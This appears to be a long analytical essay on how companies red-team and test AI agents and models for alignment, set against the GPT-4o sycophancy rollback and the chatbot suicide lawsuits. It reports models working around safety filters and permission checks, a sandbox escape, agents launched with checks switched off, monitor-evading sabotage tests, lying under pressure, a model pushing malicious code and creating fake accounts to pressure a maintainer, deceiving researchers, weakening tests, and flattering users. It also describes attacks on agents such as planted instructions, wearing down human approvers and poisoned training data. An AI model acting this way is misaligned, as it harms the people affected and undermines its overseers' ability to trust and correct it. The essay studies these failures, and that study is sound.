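Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failures to the company's taxonomy after a year of tests on deployed agents. Six involve an attacker or a compromised component, such as a malicious plug-in or text on a screen that only the agent can read. The seventh is an agent revealing how it is built. Microsoft describes leaking the hidden instructions as "mostly reputational" in a simple chatbot, but in an agent it gives an attacker a map of the system. The same leak can therefore become a serious security problem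 when a product gains tools.

Human approval was the weakness that testers exploited most consistently. They wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, an outside message set off a damaging chain of actions with no further human involvement. These findings also matter for alignment, because a company that relies on staff to approve an agent's actions would have the same weak check against an agent that misbehaved without an attacker's involvement.

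Microsoft's tools for customers have moved further in that direction than its list of failures has. According to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the older version of its Foundry tool covers only hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. The November 2025 version added checks for leaks of sensitive data, prohibited actions and "task adherence", which means whether an agent pursued the user's goal, respected the rules and used only permitted tools and steps. An agent can fail the task adherence check with no attacker present. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a free tool that lets developers write repeatable tests for agents. According to The Hacker News' *Secure AI Agents* (2026), RAMPART covers hostile and harmless situations, including unintended changes in behaviour.

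Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* that by October Microsoft was selling products that treat AI agents as insider threats, a term security staff normally use for employees who might turn on their employer.

Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) similarly announced scans of agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, to check how safely they call tools and to prevent "unauthorized execution" of business processes. These additions came as companies gave agents more access. The vendors' descriptions don't tie them to any lawsuit, and the Air Canada ruling was nearly two years old when Palo Alto began to sell brand tests. On this evidence, new product abilities explain the changes in the catalogues at least as well as new legal exposure does.

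### Should deployers leave alignment to developers?

A good defence of catalogues that concentrate on ordinary failures is that deployers and developers can fix different problems. A deployer that rents a model can't retrain it and usually can't inspect its inner workings. If it discovered that the model schemed against its overseers, it could do little except complain to the developer or switch to another model. Its customers encounter wrong refund rules and rude replies every day, and it can fix those by changing the product's instructions, data or filters. The developer has better access to the model and more specialised staff, so it would be wasteful for airlines and recruitment sites to each run a worse version of its alignment tests.

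JobStreet's feature fits this defence well. It reads a profile and writes a few paragraphs, so even a scheming model could do little damage through it. SEEK's money was better spent on checking for bias than on testing for scheming.

Agents with tools and permissions are a harder case. Suppose a company's coding agent weakens a program's tests instead of fixing the program. The agent may have misunderstood the task, obeyed an instruction that an attacker hid in the code, or learned in training that only passing the tests matters. The deployer has a defective product in every case, and Promptfoo's test can catch the defect without identifying its cause. The developer needs to know the cause, because a model that learned this behavior in training may cheat for other customers too.

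The developer also cannot do all of this testing once for everybody, because permissions differ between products. One agent's whole job may be changing passwords, which would be a serious breach if another agent did it. In Microsoft's check for prohibited actions, the tool drafts a list of forbidden actions that the customer can adapt and must confirm before the test can run. Promptfoo similarly advises people testing a bare model to skip its security and access-control tests, which include all of its coding-agent tests, among them the test for verifier sabotage. If a developer followed this advice and its customers assumed that the developer had tested for sabotage, nobody would run that test.

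Some deployers also train the model further on their own data, or download a version that somebody else has altered. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) showed how poisoned training data or a poisoned copy of a model can make a coding agent act maliciously, including by running an attacker's code. An attacker is again the cause, but the harmful behaviour comes from the model's training, and the original developer would have tested the model before it was poisoned. The argument that deployers can't retrain the model, and so can leave its tendencies to the developer, is therefore wrong for these companies.

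Deployers who want to test for overstepping face practical limits. According to Microsoft's documentation, the older Foundry tool's simulated tools could return only invented data, it had no fully sealed environment for dangerous actions, and its tests represented only hostile users. An agent that oversteps during ordinary work could pass such a test. These engineering limits would restrict testing even if no manager cared about bad publicity.

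The simple argument about brand risk overlooks that deployers can have their own reasons to test. If an agent wipes its deployer's customer database, the deployer bears most of the loss, so it has a strong reason to pay for a test beforehand. That may be why vendors now sell so many tests of this kind. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on strangers. Deployers also have little reason to pay for tests of whether an agent hides its mistakes, if it hides them so well that they never notice a loss. The developer may never hear about the concealment either, even though its model may be doing the same thing for other customers.

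## Alignment tests at the frontier developers

Deployers can sensibly leave alignment to developers only if developers test for it. The largest developers publish long accounts of their alignment tests. These accounts are the best evidence against the suspicion that commercial testing neglects AI that deceives its overseers or sabotages the work it is given.

### What fills a system card

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is for everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and goes only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 came out on 1 September and runs to about 210 pages. Its contents list gives this division, leaving out the front matter, introductions and appendix:

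| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 49 |
| Capabilities | 40 |
| Welfare of the model itself | 27 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | 18 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 |
| Cyberattack skills and safeguards | 14 |
| Misuse of agents, and instructions planted by attackers | 13 |
| Automated AI research, and an update on alignment risk | 12 |

Alignment takes up 49 pages, more than any other topic, including the model's abilities, and well over twice as many as the harmful content that users might screenshot. Page counts are a poor measure of the money or hours spent, because a strange result about a model's motives takes longer to explain than a refusal rate. Still, a company that worried only about embarrassing outputs would be unlikely to write this much about alignment.

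"Red teaming" appears in only one heading in the contents list, for a subsection on planted instructions. Anthropic calls most of its other tests evaluations or assessments. Anyone who counts only what companies label as red teaming will therefore miss nearly all the alignment work, even though much of it consists of provoking a model to see how it fails.

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. Its staff monitored the model's use inside the company, reviewed its training for cheating and lying, examined its internal workings and ran an automated audit of its behaviour. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, and better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation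 that it couldn't verify.

The monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a separate goal. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it.

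Anthropic has reported unflattering findings about its own models. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) leads with coding, physics and robotics. The new system card again has a long alignment section. According to the section list in the blogger Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it covers impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and "goal-guarding", roughly whether a model would act to protect its goals from retraining. It also includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful material to the public registries from which programmers download code. September's contents list had no heading for this test.

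Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but complains that Anthropic's decisions about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold remain "a function of vibes", whatever data the company gathers.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also tests for alignment-relevant failures, and it has had to explain the limits of those tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, the company revised the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. The distinction matters because a model that has practised on similar situations may pass without being trustworthy elsewhere. OpenAI also explained how its "honeypot" test, a staged chance to misbehave, related to the model's training and to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability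 across settings".

The same revision expanded a part on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how somebody will grade or reward it. Testing for this is very different from checking for rude replies, but OpenAI still has the older concerns too. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than its predecessor did, and applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. The overview also describes human red teaming that produced difficult requests of this sort.

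Google DeepMind has tested for the abilities a model would need in order to scheme. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) describe five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its surroundings. The models of the time did not reach worrying levels on either set of tests. These results are old and don't cover Google's current models, but they show that a third large developer had built such tests by 2025.

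### A lie under pressure

The honesty tests in Anthropic's September card include MASK, which distinguishes lying from being wrong. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in 2025.

The tester first gives the model a reason to say something false. For example, the tester might tell the model to act as a toy company's press officer and protect the company's image, and include a memo that mentions a toy recall. A reporter then asks the model whether there has been a recall. The tester also asks about the recall separately, more than once and without the pressure, to find out what the model believes. A judge, usually another AI model, compares the answers. The model has lied if it acknowledges the recall in the neutral setting but denies it to the reporter. Denying the recall in both settings counts as a mistake, and declining to answer the reporter does not count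 as a lie.

Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

In a test like this, the model lies to a customer or a member of the public because somebody instructed it to. A deployer might care about such lies because they could harm its brand or expose it to liability. Air Canada, for example, was held liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A good MASK score would not show whether a model would mislead its overseers for reasons of its own.

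### Sabotage to order

Anthropic tests for sabotage with SHADE-Arena, which Kutasov, Sun and colleagues introduced in *SHADE-Arena* (2025). The tester gives an agent an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, such as updating a family's budget spreadsheet while quietly emailing the family's bank details to a stranger. The agent works with simulated files and tools. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the record of the agent's actions and scores how suspicious they look. The agent succeeds only if software confirms that it finished both jobs and its suspicion score stayed below a set level. In the original study, the best agent succeeded 27% of the time.

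The tester tells the agent to commit sabotage here, so the result measures the model's ability, not whether it would ever choose to do this. The result is still useful because a model that can't hide sabotage is fairly safe whatever its motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on this kind of reasoning. The first claim in its misalignment argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these abilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

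A month later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As models improve at such tests, developers have to rely more on evidence about what the models are inclined to do, which is harder to get.

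### When the model suspects a test

It is harder partly because models often recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined what Anthropic disclosed about this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states checked each audit transcript for signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. Scores of 6 or more went to 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

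The complaint is that Anthropic does not estimate how much this awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This seems fair, because if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit results are too optimistic by an unknown amount. Anthropic deserves some credit, though, for publishing a figure that weakens its own evidence.

Awareness can also make behaviour worse, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when it tested Mythos 5's hacking ability in July 2026. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.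 In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

The institute's researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation to study the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when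 a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

This test of hacking skill revealed misalignment, although nobody had designed it to do so. The result suggests that testers can find failures their instructions don't name, but it took a separate investigation to work out what the failure meant.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one case, Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow,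 because the models were trying to solve the exercise throughout.

### The terms for outside testers

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to read, it came across a set that its search had missed. One of them contained the fourth of these cases, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

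METR's agreement with Anthropic over these incidents initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The terms for testing a new model are different. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It accessed the model through Anthropic's API, received answers to a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

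The lack of payment removes one conflict of interest, and METR could have refused to sign a text it thought misleading. But readers can't see what Anthropic changed, and an evaluator that wants access to the next model has some reason to avoid upsetting the developer. METR was also judging a narrow question, whether the model could speed up or automate AI research, and thought full automation unlikely. It did not try to find out whether the model would sabotage that research.

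A fuller METR study of AI research at Anthropic, published four days earlier, drew on much more internal information. METR estimated that AI was making this research about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times. Mowshowitz cites this estimate to argue that Anthropic should have declared that a risk threshold had been crossed. Critics can use an outside estimate like this as evidence even when the company doesn't change its decision.

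The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and publishes on its own website. It released its investigation of the July incident on the same day as Anthropic's separate analysis, so readers could compare the two. It also reported an incident that reflected badly on its own precautions, which a firm selling tests might be reluctant to do. But the institute needs developers to provide their models, sometimes with safeguards removed.

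An outside tester's unfavourable findings can reach the public. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that specialises in tests for scheming, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it and published the advice in the system card. The advice was presumably easier to publish because it concerned a version that customers could not buy.

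*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company chooses outside testers and what they should look at. Its staff first decide which areas matter most, based on what they expect the model to be able to do, what has gone wrong with earlier models and how people are likely to use the new one. The company then recruits people with suitable knowledge, such as scientists, security specialists or speakers of particular languages, who can refine or widen the list of areas. It chooses which version of the model they will see and gives them instructions and a way to record results. It later turns some of their findings into repeatable automated tests.

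This is a reasonable way to organise the work, and it explicitly allows for surprises, but it means that outsiders start from the company's idea of what might go wrong. It also gives extra weight to past problems, as did the taxonomy that Abercrombie and colleagues built from reported incidents. A tester who knows chemistry or regional politics will probably find failures in those areas. Testing whether an agent conceals its mistakes from its overseers takes other skills, and often more access than a chat window provides.

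### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company said the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the *Wall Street Journal* the details. According to Jackson's (2026) account of them in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model did badly on OpenAI's alignment tests, deceiving people more readily than its predecessors and being more inclined to exceed its authority to get a task done.

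Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. This kind of deception matters most for alignment. Gangwar adds that people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had led a company to withhold a model. In this case, a company did withhold one because its internal team's tests found alignment-relevant failures. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies run such tests only for show.

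Fear for the company's reputation could have played a part, though. The decision came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when the company could expect another incident to attract a lot of attention. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its permissions would also be a bad product for anyone who wanted to leave it working alone. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit and connects the decision with recent pauses in its development of other models. But he objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection applies whatever OpenAI's motives were, because a company that sets the standard, runs the test and interprets the result could decide differently under new management or in a worse quarter.

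### Why developers pay for these tests

Customer demand explains part of this work well. A business that hands a long task to an agent wants to know that the agent will respect limits and won't claim to have finished when it hasn't. Anthropic measures both. As agents take over more work, some alignment-relevant failures become ordinary product defects, and the developer loses sales over them even without a lawsuit.

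Customer pressure explains the other tests less well. Few buyers would notice if Anthropic stopped examining a model's internal states, searching its training for signs of lying or measuring how well it hides a side task. These tests look for failures that customers might never detect, the kind a company will neglect according to the incentive argument.

Regulation can't explain why frontier developers began alignment tests, because the tests are older than the rules. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described a test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test, and no law required it. Legal duties may now make it harder for a company to stop testing. Anthropic, for example, engages outside evaluators under a compliance framework it wrote to meet California's and the EU's rules on frontier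 models.

From July 2023, a few months after the GPT-4 report, companies promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, bias and models' capacity to "self-replicate". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' disclosures against the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average was 17% for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment.

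The study scored disclosure, so a company that tested thoroughly but published little would score badly, and firms have good reasons not to publish security information. Even so, the gap between OpenAI and the average is a reason not to treat the leading developers as typical, as is the earlier finding that only three of twelve companies' safety frameworks mention misalignment or loss of control.

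Conviction probably explains much of why the testing began. Some of these companies' founders and employees worried about misaligned AI before they had a product to protect. A company's convictions are hard to separate from its employees', since a company that hires alignment researchers will get alignment research and may lose the researchers if it ignores the results. Either way, the testing depends on who runs the company and who is willing to work there, and that can change faster than a law.

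Brand risk may now push developers towards alignment tests, which complicates the original suspicion. A company that fears bad publicity will look for whatever the public finds scandalous, and by the summer of 2026 this included AI agents that attacked strangers' computers. Anthropic's new test for publishing harmful material to code registries is consistent with this explanation, because it appeared after the attack on the software project had become public. But it is equally consistent with Anthropic simply having learned that its models do such things.

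But a failure can only bring bad publicity if somebody notices it. The risk of bad publicity therefore gives a developer much more reason to look for agents that break into other people's systems than for agents that quietly do poor work on a safety project and cover it up.

### Behind the redactions

Neither the system cards nor the press accounts show what share of a developer's testing budget goes to alignment. A forty-nine-page section might represent most of the testing effort or the work of a small team. Outsiders also can't tell which tests a company ran but did not report. Anthropic published its August risk report with redactions, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra without access to the model. Anthropic had Claude review both the September alignment assessment and the risk report, but this was not an independent check.

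Models used inside the companies are the hardest for outsiders to examine. In its risk report, Anthropic judges that the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its own use of its models than through customers' use. It reviews models before using them internally and monitors them afterwards. But a model that never goes on sale has no customers to complain about it, and journalists can't try it out, so the pressure to test it has to come from the developer's staff or from outsiders with a right to examine it.

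## ChatGPT's flattering update of 2025 and the suicide lawsuits

In April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. Three days after finishing the rollout, the company began to withdraw the update because ChatGPT had become too flattering, a problem that users noticed and OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and said much more about the testing.

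Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) defines it as the pursuit of human approval, including by exploiting quirks in how people judge answers. OpenAI found that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This failure was embarrassing, but it was arguably also relevant to alignment, because the model was doing something its developer did not intend. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. According to The Decoder, one OpenAI developer later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in its interactions with users. The behavior was still far from sabotage, and OpenAI reported no sign that the model had tried to mislead the people overseeing it.

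### How training on approval can produce flattery

In the last stage of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, rates its responses and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

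As an invented example, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on all the other signals combined and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on the other signals and 0.9 on user approval.

| Weight given to user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

When approval has a weight of 20% or 30%, training favours honesty, and at 40% it favours flattery. Starting from 20%, two changes that each add ten points would therefore look harmless in separate tests but would together tip the model into flattery. OpenAI's early diagnosis was similar. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

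Training strengthens whatever behavior earns high ratings, and a flattering answer can earn them more easily than a good answer, so a model can learn to flatter without wanting praise. Coding agents can learn to weaken a program's tests in the same way.

### The checks before release

The April 2025 update did badly on only one of the checks that OpenAI said it ran on new versions of ChatGPT's model at the time.

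| Check | What it looked for | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI gave no separate result |
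| Red teaming | Known and new risks, in frontier models and risky new products | OpenAI did not mention any |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it may never have qualified for red teaming. A red team might have missed the problem anyway if, like the safety tests, it had looked mainly for malicious users, because a model can flatter people who aren't trying to misuse it.

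OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the chatbot for support. But that work was not part of the release process, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some of them were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style.

OpenAI trusted good test results over a few experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was especially poor evidence because user approval was part of both the training target and the test. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will probably get them in a trial too.

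This fits the convenience explanation better than the brand-risk one. A company looking for anything embarrassing had good reason to catch a chatbot that flattered hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's testers had partly noticed the problem, but the company overrode their impressions because they were hard to quantify.

The episode also complicates Trout's argument that the market punishes companies for harming their customers. The argument holds only if customers dislike what is harming them, and the users in the trial liked the update.

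### The rollback and the promises

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

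A scandal about flattery led OpenAI to promise to treat deception more strictly. Deception is much closer than flattery to the failures that worry alignment researchers. The company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which is what the promise required, though nothing public connects that decision to the promise.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first of the best-known lawsuits over a chatbot and a suicide. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had died by suicide that February after long use of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbot characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

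Garcia's case was mainly about the app's design. Her lawyers argued that the app had few if any ways to protect her son or alert an adult to his conversations, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). Garcia also said that the company had built the chatbot mainly for sexual roleplay, and that the chatbot had presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist.

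Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge rejected that argument and let most of Garcia's claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted. The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided the case. Duffy reported for CNN that they had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Such a settlement costs the company money but produces no ruling on what a chatbot's maker should have tested.

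### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The flattering update came two weeks later, so it played no part in his death. His parents' lawsuit concerns GPT-4o as it was before the update, and the rollback returned users to an earlier version of that same model.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent, through a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy". It also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged the couple's son, Adam, from confiding in his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help with a suicide note.

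The parents put much of the blame on a change of rules. In guidelines from 2022, OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted or encouraged self-harm. The parents read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. Five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, under which the model should not "change or quit the conversation" about mental health. In the same passage, OpenAI instructed it to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. OpenAI could argue that refusing outright abandons someone in distress. The parents' lawyers cite a group of clinicians who wanted ChatGPT to respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying it isn't human and directing the user to people who can help.

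According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the Raines allege that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google, which they say "made proper safety testing impossible". In a later suit, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that months of safety testing shrank to one week. No court has accepted these accounts in the Garcia settlement or in the procedural rulings on the ChatGPT cases.

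Edelson PC's most specific point about the scope of testing comes from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% in tests that used a single harmful question, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, in which case the length of the conversation explains only part of the drop. Even so, a perfect score on single questions was clearly a poor guide to how the model would behave in a conversation.

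The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing then ended the conversation or alerted anyone. If this is right, the company could detect the danger but had not connected the detector to any effective response. Testers would have had to examine the whole product to find this failure, because no test of the model's replies would have caught it.

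### OpenAI's answer and the state of the cases

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported risk factors going back several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company pointed out that its terms forbade asking for advice about self-harm.

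OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats without the necessary context. OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The hundred referrals and the parents' allegations could both be accurate. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The number of referrals therefore doesn't show whether the whole conversation was safe. The argument about unforeseeable use also seems weaker because OpenAI had said six months earlier that it tested its models' answers to questions about suicide. But OpenAI could have foreseen such questions without foreseeing months of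 conversation with one teenager, and a court would have to decide which matters.

The Raine case has moved slowly. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with eleven other suits, with OpenAI's support and over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. In August the judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Daily Journal (2026) reported in April that a federal judge had refused to halt a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself.

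In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that a harmful product was safe. The states say sycophancy was a way to manipulate users and keep them engaged, whereas OpenAI had described it as an unintended result of training. If the states are right, GPT-4o's flattery served the company's commercial aims, and calling it misalignment is too kind to OpenAI. The April 2025 rollback counts against the strongest version of that claim, since OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked.

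The same suits include complaints about agents that act deceptively or maliciously against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Litigation that began over harmful conversations has also started to cover alignment-relevant failures.

### What moved the tests

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy within a week of the public complaints and almost four months before the Raines sued. Garcia's suit was already under way, but it was against another developer. The research on emotional reliance existed before the scandal but had not entered the release process, so publicity seems to have changed what OpenAI tested for by giving it a reason to use work it already had. OpenAI also said it had learned from the episode that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been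 a primary focus.

The conversation tests in the GPT-5 system card predate the Raine lawsuit by 19 days, so they can't have been a response to it. The press was already reporting on users whose delusions had deepened during long chats, and one such article prompted Georgetown Law's brief.

The lawsuits more likely explain what followed. The Raines asked for parental controls, among other safeguards, and OpenAI introduced some in September 2025, within weeks of the filing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The post also discussed the lawsuits, though OpenAI said it would keep improving its technology regardless of them. The post gave no scores, so readers could not tell whether the models had improved since the earlier 73.5% result.

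Commercial pressure also pushed OpenAI to loosen its safeguards. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman wrote that restrictions meant to protect some users' mental health had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many others. He said that OpenAI had new tools and had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", so it could safely relax most of the restrictions. He also said that an upcoming version would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. The Raines' lawyers dispute that OpenAI had mitigated any of these issues.

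### Flattery as a symptom

A test that simulates a user in distress checks for one dangerous result of sycophancy. It can save lives, and companies should run it whatever their motives. But a model can pass by learning to recognise distress and switch to careful replies, while still agreeing with everyone else.

A tester could check more directly for a tendency to flatter by showing a model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and seeing whether its opinion changes. The MASK honesty test similarly compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. A developer can also compare models whose training gave different weight to user approval, which an outside red team can't do.

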